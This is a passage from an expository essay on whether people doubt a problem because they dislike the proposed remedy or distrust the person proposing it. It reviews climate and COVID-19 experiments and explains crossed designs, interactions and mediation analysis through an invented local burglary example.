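Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, recruited 1,850 people through Mechanical Turk in July 2018. Participants read that climate change threatened either the environment, through floods, droughts and wildfires, or national security, through migration and conflict over land and water. As in the previous experiment, every message proposed the same remedy, which here was more energy efficiency and renewable energy to cut emissions. The message was attributed to climate scientists, military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or no named source, so there were ten versions with about 185 readers each.

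Republicans who read an environmental warning from Republican leaders were more likely to see climate change as a threat to the environment, and to believe that scientists agreed about it, than Republicans who read the same warning with no source. When the warning came from Democratic leaders, it caused a backlash. Republican readers were then more convinced than those given no source that human-caused climate change was a hoax and that politics drove climate research. The proposal was the same in each version, so dislike of its wording cannot explain the difference.

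Participants may still have imagined different policies. "Promote renewable energy" could suggest business opportunities when a Republican leader recommends it and new taxes when a Democrat does, just as people can interpret the same peace plan differently depending on who proposed it. Bolsen and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought the remedy would involve.

Military leaders made people overall more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security, whichever message they delivered. But they did not change how many people thought that climate change was happening or that scientists agreed about it.

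Climate scientists were less persuasive than Bolsen and colleagues had expected. Their environmental warning was no more effective than the same warning with no named source. When they delivered the national security message, readers became less likely to believe that climate change was happening or that scientists agreed about it. *Climate scientists may not be the best communicators of climate threats*, by Risa Palm and Toby Bolsen in The Conversation, described scientists as the least effective source overall. Readers may have thought that scientists were speaking outside their field or had begun to campaign. Dislike of scientists is a less likely reason, because it should also have weakened their environmental message.

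Some of these results are probably flukes. Bolsen and colleagues compared eight versions that named a source with anonymous ones on seven measures, which makes 56 comparisons, not counting separate analyses of Republicans and Democrats. They counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in ten, so they should have found five or six significant results by chance. They found at least 13, which suggests that the source matters but doesn't justify confidence in any one finding. The two results that suggest a backlash among Republicans had *p*-values of .05, and Republicans were probably only a minority of the about 185 people who read each version.

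### Deciding who counts as an expert

People's opinion of a speaker can affect their belief in a problem, and their beliefs about the problem can also affect their opinion of the speaker. Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed this in a 2011 experiment on how people recognise scientific experts. They invented scientists with excellent credentials, including Robert Linden, a professor of meteorology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some participants read that Linden thought humans were causing dangerous warming, and others read that he thought the evidence was too weak to say so. All of them then judged whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

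Linden's credentials were the same in both versions, but how people saw him depended largely on his conclusion. *Tribal Politics*, a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes a popular retelling in which Republicans called him a quack when he accepted climate change and Democrats called him one when he rejected it. Kahan and his colleagues sorted people by their values rather than by party, using the same categories as in the later geoengineering experiment. Hierarchical individualists were more likely to see Linden as an expert when he played down the danger, and egalitarian communitarians when he warned of it.

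In effect, people with opposing values could each count a majority of scientists on their own side, because each group left out the scientists who disagreed with it. This makes it harder to persuade people by telling them that scientists agree. It also complicates the usual evidence for proponent aversion. When a survey finds that people who distrust climate scientists also doubt climate change, either attitude may have caused the other.

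One could partly defend the participants. Someone already confident that warming is harmless has some reason to think less of a meteorologist who says otherwise, just as a chess player would doubt a supposed grandmaster who recommended an obviously bad move. But most participants knew far less about the climate than a chess player knows about chess, so they should have given Linden's degrees and post more weight.

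### Trust in climate scientists

Recent surveys confirm that people who trust climate scientists more are also more likely to believe in climate change. In a 2025 study of 55 countries by Todorova and colleagues, trust in climate scientists was the strongest predictor, among the factors examined, of both climate beliefs and support for climate policy. People also consistently trust climate scientists less than scientists in general. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026) cites both findings and treats raising trust as a possible way to change minds about the climate.

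Americans seem to doubt climate scientists' motives more than their ability. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, only 32 per cent said that the best available science influenced climate researchers' findings most of the time, and only 23 per cent said that concern for the public's best interests did. In *There is not one public*, Bhatti and Wald (2026) asked 927 Americans about scientists working on extreme heat and on a foodborne disease. They sorted participants into five groups, from enthusiasts to people estranged from science, and all five rated scientists' competence higher than their integrity or goodwill.

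People who thought that scientists had good motives tended to find them more credible. Bhatti and Wald measured everything in one survey, so they could not show which opinion came first, and neither of their topics was climate change. But the ratings suggest that more evidence of climate scientists' expertise may do little to reduce distrust among people who already accept that they are experts. Similarly, a resident who thinks that Vickers can count, but wants the cameras for his own reasons, will not change her mind when auditors confirm his arithmetic.

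Some of the suspicion may be partisan. Pielke, in *The Legacy of Al Gore's "An Inconvenient Truth" 20 Years Later*, cites a 2009 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the country's largest general scientific society, which found that 55 per cent were Democrats and 6 per cent Republicans. He argues that leading scientists were increasingly associating themselves with Democratic politics when Gore spoke to the society. If Republicans noticed, some may have reacted to a message from scientists as they would to one from Democrats, even when it carried no politician's name.

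Efforts to raise conservatives' trust in scientists have had little success so far. In a registered report published in 2025, Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens found that messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists.

The 2026 megastudy is more ambitious. Its organisers registered the plan in April 2026, before collecting data. They invited other researchers to propose short texts or conversations that might raise trust in climate scientists, and chose 20 from more than 100 proposals. Some explain peer review or show that old climate models predicted warming accurately. One presents Bob Inglis as a former sceptic, and three use chatbots. A control group reads about neckties, baseball or types of dance.

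The plan is to measure trust on four dimensions (competence, integrity, benevolence and openness) and then belief in climate change. The organisers will question the control group and people from the five most effective conditions again a week later. This design can show whether an intervention that raises trust also raises belief, which ordinary surveys cannot. But a text about accurate climate models might raise both directly, because it contains evidence that the planet is warming. A portrait of Todd Cherry, a researcher who is active in his local community and does work that matters to it, is a better test of proponent aversion because, like the story of Vickers and the lost dog, it is mainly about the messenger.

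## Telling the two apart

Many Americans who distrust climate scientists also dislike carbon taxes, so a survey that records both attitudes cannot show which one makes people doubt global warming. Most experiments so far have varied either the remedy or the messenger and kept the other constant. This gives a fair estimate of one effect, but it cannot show how the two compare in size or whether one strengthens the other.

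### Why they tend to arrive together

People can infer something about a proposer's politics from the remedy. Residents who hear only that an unnamed councillor wants cameras on every street can guess that he talks a lot about crime and worries little about surveillance. Those who dislike that sort of politician have a reason to doubt him before they learn his name. The Republicans in Campbell and Kay's research may have drawn a similar conclusion about whoever was calling for regulation.

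A politician known for a particular remedy also brings that remedy to mind. If Councillor Vickers has campaigned for cameras at every election, people will start thinking about the levy as soon as he mentions burglary. Republicans who saw Al Gore on the news may likewise have thought of emission limits.

Rhein's *When Demand for Change Backfires* gives a recent example: Green parties in government have faced a public backlash against climate policies, including some whose core ideas earlier governments had outlined. The remedy became more concrete at the same time as the proponent changed, so the backlash does not show that voters objected to the Greens and not to the policies. Unlike an outline, a law that is about to take effect may cost a household a good deal of money.

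Researchers can measure each aversion separately with a crossed design, an experiment that varies the remedy and the proponent independently.

### Four versions of one announcement

Suppose a researcher recruits 400 residents who dislike cameras, would welcome free door locks, distrust Vickers and trust the fire chief. All of them read that burglaries rose from 212 to 250. She randomly assigns 100 to each of four announcements, in which either the chief or Vickers presents the figures and proposes either locks or cameras. The residents then rate how strongly they believe that burglary is a growing problem, from 0 to 100. The averages below are invented.

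| Who announced the figures | Proposed free locks | Proposed cameras | Effect of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire chief (trusted) | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Vickers (distrusted) | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Effect of the proponent | 10 | 10 | |

Belief in the problem is 20 points lower when the proposed remedy is cameras than when it is locks, whoever proposes it. It is 10 points lower when Vickers proposes the remedy than when the chief does, whichever remedy it is. In this town, solution aversion is twice as strong as proponent aversion.

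If the researcher had tested only the chief with locks and Vickers with cameras, she would have found averages of 70 and 40. The 30-point gap could have come from the cameras, from Vickers, or from any mix of the two, and she could not have told which. With 10,000 residents, she would have measured the gap more precisely but still not known how much each contributed.

In politics, people tend to hear remedies they like from politicians they trust, and remedies they dislike from politicians they distrust. Adjusting survey results for people's opinions of both the remedy and the politician therefore often works poorly. The adjustment relies on the few people who trust the politician but dislike the remedy, or the reverse, and they may be unusual in other ways.

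Kahan's geoengineering experiment compared two remedies proposed by the same academy. Bolsen and colleagues compared different messengers who all proposed the same remedy. Combining the two studies would not show how people respond to the untested pairings of remedy and proposer, because the studies used different people, different questions and messages written seven years apart.

Like Campbell and Kay's experiments, the invented table has no baseline. The researcher could add a version with no remedy and another with no named speaker, which would make nine combinations. If residents who read only the chief's figures averaged 65, cameras would have lowered belief by 15 points and locks would have raised it by 5. Kafka, Campbell and Kay call that kind of increase solution attraction.

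### When one effect depends on the other

In the table, cameras have the same effect whoever proposes them. If the effect depended on the proponent, there would be an interaction between the remedy and the proponent. Suppose the average for Vickers with cameras were 20 instead of 40, with the other three averages unchanged. Cameras would then lower belief by 20 points when the chief proposed them and by 40 when Vickers did. This could happen if residents suspected that Vickers had a friend in the camera business and therefore doubted his figures.

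Because the remedy and the speaker interact here, no single figure gives the share of the doubt due to the cameras. Belief falls by 50 points from the chief proposing locks to Vickers proposing cameras. Replacing locks with cameras accounts for 20 of those points if the chief is speaking and 40 if Vickers is. The average, 30, is a reasonable summary but does not match the effect for either speaker.

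An interaction can also hide an effect. If residents stopped listening as soon as they saw Vickers's name, his averages might be 40 with locks and 40 with cameras. A researcher who used only Vickers would conclude that the town has no solution aversion, even though the same residents believe the chief 20 points less when he proposes cameras instead of locks.

The margin of error on the interaction is twice the margin on either separate effect, as in Campbell and Kay's Study 3. Measuring the interaction as precisely as either separate effect would take 1,600 people instead of 400, so a nonsignificant interaction in a small experiment is often weak evidence that there is no interaction.

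In *Whose policy is it anyway?*, Diamond and Zhou (2022) asked 2,145 participants to consider clean energy policies. They used a version of a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge proposals whose features the researchers vary at random and independently. Business, environmental or labour groups argued for each policy, saying either that it would address climate change or that it would create jobs. Messages about jobs raised support most when they came from business or environmental groups.

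Labour groups may have been weak messengers on jobs because people expect a union to say that a policy creates jobs, and may learn little when it does. Diamond and Zhou also found that messages that worked for one party did not backfire with the other, and often raised its support too. But they varied the argument for a policy, not the remedy, and measured support for the policy, not belief in climate change.

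Zhou's earlier experiment, published as *Boomerangs versus javelins*, also had a crossed design, but its result was much more discouraging. In March 2014, Zhou gave each member of a nationally representative sample of 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents either one of eight paragraphs or, as a control, a single sentence asking them to consider climate change as a political issue. Each paragraph paired one of four themes, including free markets and natural disasters, with one of two speakers, a former Republican congressman or a Democrat.

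Every combination of theme and speaker left readers more opposed to government action than the control group. Among people very interested in politics, about a third of the sample, the effects were two to three times as large. The messenger may still matter, because with only about 210 readers per speaker, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between speakers.

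All eight paragraphs also ended with a call for public action, so none of them only described the problem. Republicans may have resisted that call, which would explain why neither the theme nor the speaker made any difference. It would also fit the more encouraging results from Benegal and Scruggs, in whose study Republican politicians corrected a claim about the science.

### Remedies that damage a reputation

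Random assignment ensures that Vickers proposes locks as often as cameras, but readers can still revise their opinion of him when they see what he proposes. If he offers free locks, they may like him more than they did before. The experiment in *Controversy matters* measured this kind of change for Dr Wilson, the invented scientist whose opinion piece sometimes recommended a law.

The 2,453 participants rated Wilson's credibility from 1 to 8, on qualities such as expertise, honesty and concern for society. Beforehand, 202 other people had rated each law from 1 to 5 for how controversial it was. The table shows the four most controversial laws and how much each changed Wilson's credibility compared with when he described only the dangers.

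| Law that Wilson recommended | How controversial it was | Change in his credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory yearly flu shots | 4.10 | −0.38 |
| Regulation to deal with climate change | 3.82 | +0.01 |
| Restrictions on medicinal marijuana | 3.50 | +0.17 |
| Limits on building near the coast, because of severe weather | 3.17 | +0.26 |

Only the changes for flu and severe weather were statistically significant. The loss over flu was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is noticeable but not ruinous. More controversial laws did more harm to Wilson's reputation, though four laws are too few to establish a rule. *Controversy matters* puts more emphasis on how personal each law was. A compulsory injection affects everybody, but most people do not own land by the sea.

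Wilson gained points when his proposals were milder, 0.29 for tax rebates on solar panels and 0.28 for severe weather alerts. People may want an expert who describes a danger to tell them what to do about it, as long as the answer is not too alarming.

The flu mandate also changed how readers saw Wilson's motives. On a seven-point scale, they were 0.68 points less inclined to think he wanted to give impartial information and 0.54 points more inclined to attribute his article to his political views. They had read the same facts about flu as everyone else in the flu groups.

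If those readers also came to doubt that flu was dangerous, which the experiment did not measure, they would show both solution aversion and proponent aversion. Dislike of compulsory injections would have made them distrust Wilson, and distrust of Wilson would have made them doubt his facts. Researchers could test this by having a hospital statistician report the danger and Wilson recommend only the mandate. If readers then believed in the danger as firmly as people who had read about no mandate, the original doubt must have come through distrust of Wilson. If they remained doubtful, the mandate itself would be the more likely cause.

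Campaigning seems to damage scientists' credibility slightly in some settings and not at all in others. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, showed Americans profiles of two environmental scientists, one of them an activist. In their first study, with 491 people, participants rated a scientist who attended rallies as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public lectures, but just as persuasive. A preregistered second study, with 636 people, replaced the rallies with civil disobedience. Participants again rated the activist less favorably, and they also trusted the activist's whole field less.

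van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists*, reached the more cheerful conclusion in their title after an experiment with 1,000 Dutch people. Their participants read about the effects of putting more greenery in gardens. Hardly anyone objects to a shrub, so this result may not conflict with Thürmer's. It fits the pattern of Wilson's milder proposals, which tended to help him.

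### Advice to use less hot water

Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020), in *Don’t Tell Me What to Do*, varied both the remedy and the source, and measured belief in the problem. They recruited 1,915 people through Mechanical Turk, all of whom read a statement about the threat of climate change. Some read only that statement. Others also read recommendations for voluntary changes in behaviour, such as using less hot water, or for new laws, such as limits on carbon emissions. The messages either named a climate scientist as the source or gave no specific source.

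Frost (2020) reports in *People are fed up with ‘eco-friendly tips’, says new climate study*, for Euronews, that there were six messages. This fits two sources combined with three endings, with roughly 320 readers for each message.

Compared with people who had read only the statement, those who also read the advice about personal behaviour were less willing to reduce their own emissions and to support candidates who favoured climate action. They trusted climate scientists less and were less likely to believe that climate change was speeding up. Frost reports that they were also less likely to say that humans were causing it. All of these effects occurred whether or not a scientist had given the advice.

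Because some people read the statement alone, the experiment has a baseline, so something in the advice must have lowered belief.

The experiment is less informative about proponents. It compared a source something like the fire chief with an unnamed one, and did not include a distrusted source like Vickers. Palm and colleagues showed that the advice backfired without a scientist's name on it, but a more divisive messenger could still have made a difference.

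The loss of trust in scientists shows how a survey could mislead. A pollster who questioned these people afterwards would find that those who distrusted climate scientists also tended to doubt parts of climate science, and might well conclude that distrust had caused the doubt. But the researchers had lowered both trust and belief by telling a random selection of people to change their habits.

Advice about behaviour put off people across the political spectrum, Republicans much more than Democrats, but recommendations for new laws did not, Palm told the environmental news site Grist. This fits poorly with a simple account of solution aversion, in which Republicans should mind regulation more than voluntary advice. One possible reason is that Republicans already expect a message about climate change to end in regulation, so mentioning it added little. Another is that a law on emissions seems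 to affect power stations and car makers, while advice about hot water applies to the reader.

The size of the remedy may also have affected people's view of the problem. Sarah McFarland Taylor, a religious studies scholar who writes about environmental virtue, told Grist that tips of this sort were "absurd" next to the scale of climate change. Someone told that the answer is to use less hot water could reasonably infer that the problem is not very big. They would be treating the remedy as a clue to what the speaker really thinks, and could become more doubtful without disliking the advice.

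### Being told what to do

Palm also told Grist that people may deny a problem when they feel their freedom is threatened. Psychologists use the term reactance for resistance to such threats. It differs from solution aversion because people can feel it even about a remedy they like. A man who has bought new door locks and plans to fit them at the weekend may leave them in the box if Vickers orders him to fit them by Friday.

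*When communication meets reactance*, an article on the University of Hamburg blog Climate Matters, describes how reactance develops. People first see a message as interfering with their freedom to think or act. They become angry, look for reasons the message is wrong, and may question the messenger's credibility. Then they restore their sense of freedom, perhaps by ignoring the message or doing the opposite. Some become surer of the view they already held, much as the Republicans in Zhou's study did.

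A single irritating sentence could lead someone to question the speaker, which looks like proponent aversion, and to find reasons why the message is wrong. Those reasons can include doubts about the problem, which look like solution aversion. This could happen even if the person had no strong feelings about the speaker or the remedy.

People's opinions about particular remedies do not reveal which motive is behind them. *When Visual Communication Backfires* cites Swiss figures in which 81 per cent of people said they would pay more for local and seasonal products, but only 43 per cent would live in a smaller home and 40 per cent would give up their car. Giving up a car takes money and time, and it also restricts where a person can go, so someone could refuse for either reason.

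There is better evidence that people can favour a remedy and still resist being forced into it. Universität Konstanz (2026) reported on a representative survey in which strict rules could put off even supporters of climate-friendly policy. In its press release, the university also pointed out that seat-belt requirements and smoking bans had worked very well in the past. People's resistance to a rule when surveyed is therefore a poor guide to how they will behave once it is in force.

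To isolate reactance, researchers have to change how forcefully a message tells people to act while keeping the remedy and the speaker the same. *Is it Up to Me or Them?* (Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks, 2023) did this with an online article about transport. Its 623 participants read recommendations for either individual behaviour change or new policies, in more or less controlling language. People felt that the article threatened their freedom more when the language was more controlling and when the recommendations were for individuals. The recommendations for individuals also led people to argue back more and to support what was recommended less.

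In a German experiment published in 2026, Laura Bilfinger and colleagues also varied the source. According to Climate Matters, the appeals came from either scientists or activists, and asked people to change their own behaviour, for example by taking the bus, or to support political measures such as speed limits. Appeals to change personal behaviour again seemed more threatening and led to more anger and counterarguments. They also lowered people's opinion of the expertise, integrity and benevolence of both scientists and activists.

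The German results that Climate Matters describes match the loss of trust in Palm's experiment, although the country and the messengers were different. In both, telling people how to live made them think less of the speaker, so some apparent proponent aversion may be a reaction to what the speaker asked for. However, the German results concern people's reactions to the appeal and the speaker, not whether they believed in climate change.

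Researchers can mistake existing suspicion for reactance. Van der Linden, Maibach and Leiserowitz examined the claim that telling sceptics about the scientific consensus on climate change provokes reactance. People who questioned climate change were more likely to call the message manipulative, but this was true in every condition of the experiment, so the message had not caused their suspicion.

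The burglary experiment could test all three explanations by adding wording as a third factor. The speaker would tell half the residents that they must accept the locks or cameras, and ask the other half to consider accepting them. Two speakers, two remedies and two wordings make eight versions, with 50 of the 400 residents reading each. If the effect of cameras disappeared when the speaker only asked, residents had been objecting more to the order than to the cameras.

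### Questions for a real case

Outside an experiment, as with a neighbour or a newspaper columnist, one can look for occasions when either the remedy or the messenger changed and see whether the person's doubt persisted.

Grist described a Facebook advertisement by the American Conservation Coalition, a free-market environmental group, in which a student offered tips such as buying reusable sandwich bags. The top comment was, "Any chance we could prove the 'science' first?" If the commenter was a conservative, proponent aversion is a less obvious explanation, because the group was an unusually friendly messenger. He may have disliked the tips, or he may have doubted the science for years. His comments on a post by the same group about something like new nuclear power stations would help to show which. If he didn't object to the science there, the tips would be the more likely cause of his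 doubt. If he raised the same objection, the tips probably had little to do with it.

The test for Martin is whether he also doubts Vickers's reports when they come with no proposal, such as a count of the potholes in town. If he does, he distrusts Vickers. The test for Joan is whether she accepted the police figures in earlier years, when nobody was proposing cameras. The comparison works best when the evidence is about equally strong both times, since a person may accept one set of figures and reject another because the second is worse.

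Asking people for their reasons is less useful, because they may not know what influenced them. Cohen's students sincerely denied that their party had influenced their views. Asking people to imagine a different speaker has the same weakness, because a doubter who says he would have believed the fire chief is guessing, even if he is right.

People can run a small version of the test on themselves. Someone reading an article about burglary can stop after the figures and write down how likely he thinks it is that burglary is rising, before reading what the writer wants to do about it. If he wrote 70 per cent and wants to lower it to 50 after reading a proposal for cameras, he can check whether the proposal told him anything new about burglary.

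## Public health

In 2020 many governments tried to slow COVID-19 by ordering people to stay at home. In an American survey that April, 54 per cent of conservatives thought it more important for the government to respect civil liberties than to protect public safety, compared with 16 per cent of liberals. Conservatives also thought the disease less dangerous than liberals did, as solution aversion would predict.

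Republicans worried less than Democrats about COVID-19, which surprised psychologists because earlier studies had tied conservatism to greater worry about infection. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats about Ebola, according to the Voter Study Group, a research project on American public opinion. Americans did not have to close their churches and bars during the Ebola outbreak of 2014, but Barack Obama was also president then, while Donald Trump was in office when COVID-19 arrived. The reversal could therefore have come from the remedy, the proponent or both.

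### Two videos and a death toll

Chu, Yang and Liu (2021), in *Not My Pandemic*, adapted Campbell and Kay's climate experiment to the pandemic. In September 2020 they recruited 611 Americans online, about half Republicans and half Democrats, and kept the 438 who finished the survey and passed its attention checks. Each participant watched a one-minute video that stressed either strict government policies to control the virus or competition between companies. Both versions ended with the same expert projections that 280,000 Americans would die by the end of the year if the public followed health guidelines and 480,000 if it did not. Participants then used a slider to give their own estimate for each case.

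Conservatives and strong supporters of free markets tended to give lower estimates after the video about regulation than after the one about markets. Liberals' estimates did not differ significantly between the videos, but liberals were significantly less supportive of emergency use authorisation for COVID-19 vaccines after the market video. This procedure lets doctors use a product before regulators fully approve it.

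Only the death estimates measure belief in the problem. A liberal who opposed authorising a vaccine early could have thought that the virus was as deadly as ever but that the vaccine was insufficiently tested, which is a judgement about the remedy. The experiment therefore found evidence of solution aversion among conservatives but not among liberals, although the two results look symmetrical.

The two death estimates differ in how well they measure how dangerous people think the virus is. An estimate of deaths in a country that ignores the guidelines mostly reflects that belief. An estimate for a country that follows them also depends on how well the person thinks the guidelines work, so someone who feared the virus but had great faith in masks could give a low number. Ideology changed how people responded to the videos only on the estimate that assumes people follow the guidelines, while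 support for free markets did so only on the estimate that assumes they don't. Two political measures and two estimates gave four chances to find the predicted pattern, and it appeared in two of them.

Chu and colleagues kept specific measures out of the videos so that a conservative who was happy to wear a mask would not be reacting to masks. But as in Campbell and Kay's Study 2, the remedy gave participants a clue to the politics of the person recommending it. Only a design that varied the remedy and that person's politics independently could separate distrust of the person from dislike of regulation.

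### What mediation analysis can show

*Why are conservatives less concerned about the coronavirus (COVID-19) than liberals?* (2021), by the psychologist Luke Conway and his colleagues, reports four survey studies, with more than 3,000 participants over almost ten months, that compared three explanations. Conservatives' political beliefs might have given them a motive to worry less. They might have had less direct experience of the disease, which at first hit liberal places such as New York hardest. Or they might have seen and trusted more of the conservative messages that played it down.

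In all four studies, the political explanation accounted for more of the difference in concern than experience or messaging did. *Why Conservatives and Liberals Are Not Experiencing the Same Pandemic* (Conway, 2020) describes the first three studies in more detail. Participants rated how threatening they found COVID-19, how much it had affected them and which political outcomes they wanted. Of six political goals, those about government-imposed distancing rules had the strongest effects. Conway's explanation is that conservatives have a reason to find the disease less frightening, because a frightening disease would justify rules they dislike.

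The researchers used mediation analysis, as Campbell and Kay had for their survey on climate change. The method divides the gap between two groups into a part that a third factor accounts for and a part that it does not. In an invented example, conservatives score 10 points lower than liberals on a 100-point scale of concern about the virus, and 20 points lower on support for distancing rules. Among people with the same politics in this example, each extra point of support for the rules goes with 0.4 points more concern. Support for the rules therefore accounts for 20 × 0.4 = 8 of the 10 points, leaving 2.

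The same calculation can count against an explanation. If conservatives scored only 5 points lower on experience of the disease, and each point of experience went with 0.1 points more concern, experience would account for half a point of the gap in concern. It would be a poor explanation, provided that the survey measured experience well. *Examining the Left‐Right Divide Through the Lens of a Global Crisis* tested in this way whether conservatives took the pandemic less seriously because they were more inclined to believe in conspiracies. That inclination accounted for only 6.8 per cent of the gap.

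As with Campbell and Kay's survey, the calculation cannot show which belief came first. Support for the rules would account for the same 8 points if conservatives opposed the rules because they thought the virus was mild. Conway wrote that policy preferences were influencing perceptions of the threat, which is plausible but comes from his theory, not the calculation.

The method also favours factors that resemble the outcome. Wanting the government to enforce distancing during a pandemic is similar to worrying about the pandemic, so the two will correlate whatever the cause. Watching particular news programmes resembles worry less, and people report it less accurately. Messaging could also have worked by changing people's political wishes. If a radio host persuaded listeners that lockdowns were tyranny, and they then decided the virus was harmless, the analysis could attribute that belief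 mostly to their dislike of lockdowns and very little to the host.

Conway also acknowledged that his results could not show whether conservatives were playing down the threat (solution aversion) or liberals were exaggerating it because they liked the rules (solution attraction).

The gap between conservatives and liberals was smaller among people whom the disease had affected more, although differences in experience did not explain the gap overall. This fits the view that motivated reasoning depends on some room for doubt, because someone with a relative on a ventilator has less room to doubt that the disease is serious.

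Two more surveys, from late March and early April 2020, fit Conway's explanation. *Is COVID-19 Scary?*, a Tuck School of Business article about research by Kyung, Thomas and Krishna, reports that conservatives gave lower estimates than liberals of the risk to the nation but higher estimates of their own risk of dying. A high national toll was the main argument for lockdowns, whereas people could fear for their own lives without supporting any policy. If conservatives had generally dismissed the disease, both estimates should have been lower.

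### Distrust, and a correlation that disappeared

Samore, Fessler and colleagues (2021), in *Of pathogens and party lines*, found a larger role for distrust than Conway's team did. They surveyed Americans twice in the spring and summer of 2020, with 906 usable participants each time, about precautions such as wearing masks, keeping a distance and disinfecting things. Democrats reported more precautions than Republicans, by about a third of a standard deviation.

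Among Democrats, people with more socially conservative views took more precautions, as older research on conservatism and infection would predict. Among Republicans, social conservatism and precautions were unrelated. Samore and his colleagues suspected that two influences were cancelling each other out. Socially conservative Republicans might be more wary of germs, which would lead to more precautions, but also less trusting of scientists, which would lead to fewer. Statisticians call a factor like trust in scientists a suppressor when it hides a relationship that would otherwise be visible.

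The team tested many possible suppressors in the first survey and found four: trust in scientists, trust in liberal and moderate sources, use of liberal news media, and economic conservatism. After the team adjusted for these, social conservatism predicted precautions among Republicans nearly as well as among Democrats. In the second survey, the adjusted relationship was about half as strong among Republicans and fell just short of statistical significance.

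Three of the four factors concern sources of information, and so point towards proponent aversion. Economic conservatism, which includes a preference for limited government, is closer to dislike of the remedy. UCLA Health's press release *Conservatives' sensitivity to pandemic threat suppressed by distrust of science, media* added that Republicans and independents had focused on the economic harm of lockdowns and on threats to their liberty. The paper gives that claim less support, because people's ratings of the pandemic's specific threats to health, the economy and liberty did not qualify as suppressors.

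Samore and Conway need not contradict each other, because they measured different things. Conway asked how threatening people found the virus, while Samore asked what they did about it. People may skip masks because they think the virus is mild, because they think masks are useless, or because they have run out of them. Conway's team also measured trust in conservative messages, whereas distrust of scientists and liberal sources mattered in Samore's surveys.

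International evidence suggests that conservatism alone did not make people doubt the virus. Stroebe, vanDellen and colleagues (2021), in *Politicization of COVID-19 health-protective behaviors in the United States*, found that conservatives saw less risk and took fewer precautions, but that these links were stronger among 10,923 Americans than among 51,986 people in other countries. They attribute the difference to American politicians and media, who had played down the disease. But hostility to government rules may be a bigger part of conservatism in the United States than in, say, Italy or Japan, in which case solution aversion would also predict a stronger effect among Americans.

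### The same lockdown from different politicians

In August 2020, Flores, Cole and colleagues ran an experiment with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, published as *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (2022). Each person read one of two plans. One prioritized public health, with an 18-month lockdown and severe restrictions, and the other prioritized economic recovery, with a six-month lockdown and fewer restrictions. The researchers attributed the plan to liberal politicians (Democrats in the United States), conservative politicians (Republicans), a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization. Because the plan and its proposer varied independently, the researchers could measure the effect of each.

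Participants rated their support on a scale from −3 to +3. The table leaves out people who sided with neither political camp.

| Who proposed the plan | Average support |
|---|---|
| Politicians from the other side | 0.66 |
| A coalition of both sides | 0.93 |
| Experts | 0.99 |
| Politicians from the participant's own side | 1.00 |

Compared with a plan from experts, people supported a plan from their opponents less, but they did not support one from their own side more. Nicholson found the same imbalance when he attributed American policies to Obama and McCain. A plan from a coalition of both sides received almost as much support as one from experts, so opponents' backing reduced support only slightly when a participant's own politicians also backed the plan.

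Leaf Van Boven, the senior researcher, said in a University of Colorado Boulder press release that people are "much more swayed by who the policy represents" than by what it is. The averages do not support this as a general claim. Average support was 1.26 for the public health plan and 0.49 for the economic plan. That difference of 0.77 is more than twice the 0.34 difference between plans proposed by a participant's own politicians and plans proposed by opposing ones. He has a better case if he meant the division between left and right. Liberals and conservatives differed by only 0.14 in their average support, so whatever divided them had more to do with the proposer than with the plans. Participants also preferred the plan with the longer lockdown, even though protests against lockdowns were getting a lot of attention at the time.

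The proposer mattered most in Sweden and Italy and made practically no difference in the United Kingdom. The effect in the United States, where most of the evidence on this subject comes from, was not significantly larger than the average.

Before showing anyone a plan, the researchers asked how much participants liked and trusted each group and how warmly they felt towards it. On average people rated opposing politicians −1.76, their own politicians 0.65 and experts 1.15, again on a scale from −3 to +3. Those who felt better about a proposer tended to support the proposer's plan more, and because the ratings came first, the plan could not have changed their feelings. But the team did not vary those feelings experimentally, and acknowledged that it would need to do so to establish cause. That November the team found the same main pattern among 2,463 of the American participants, using proposals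 for sharing vaccines with other countries.

Flores and colleagues measured support for remedies, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone came to doubt the virus because an opponent had proposed a lockdown. The effect on support was also modest, a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The strongly partisan students in Cohen's study changed their ratings of welfare policies by far more.

### Trump, Biden and neckties

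Once vaccines arrived, Republicans remained much more hesitant than Democrats. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment run in March 2021 with 1,480 Republicans and people who leaned Republican. Some watched a two-minute clip of Trump encouraging vaccination and read an essay that credited Republicans with the vaccines. Others watched Joe Biden, then president, do the same and read an essay that credited Democrats. A control group learned about neckties.

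Among the 1,143 unvaccinated participants, those who saw Trump's clip reported vaccination intentions 7.0 per cent higher than those who saw Biden's, and 5.7 per cent higher than the control group. These are relative increases from a low starting point. The 7.0 per cent corresponds to a difference of 0.028 on a measure that averaged about 0.4, so Trump's clip raised intentions only slightly.

Biden's endorsement had almost no effect on people's own intentions to get vaccinated. But it made Republicans less willing than the control group to encourage others to get vaccinated, and made them view the vaccine more negatively, for example on whether its benefits outweighed its risks. This resembles the backlash that Merkley and Stecula described for climate change, though here the backlash was against the remedy. Pink's team did not report whether Biden's clip changed how dangerous people thought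 COVID-19 was, a change that proponent aversion would require.

Compared with the control group, Trump's endorsement raised intentions to get vaccinated but did not significantly improve people's opinion of the vaccine. Some Republicans therefore seem to have become more willing to take the vaccine without thinking better of it. One reason may be that they believed Republican leaders would want them vaccinated. In the researchers' mediation analysis, this belief accounted for 28 per cent of the difference between the Trump and Biden groups and 47 per cent of the difference between the Trump and control groups. James Druckman, one of the researchers, said in Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans?* (2021) that participants reported following the cue "because they would do what they were told." Pink and colleagues wanted experimental tests of this explanation because the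 usual doubts about mediation analysis apply.

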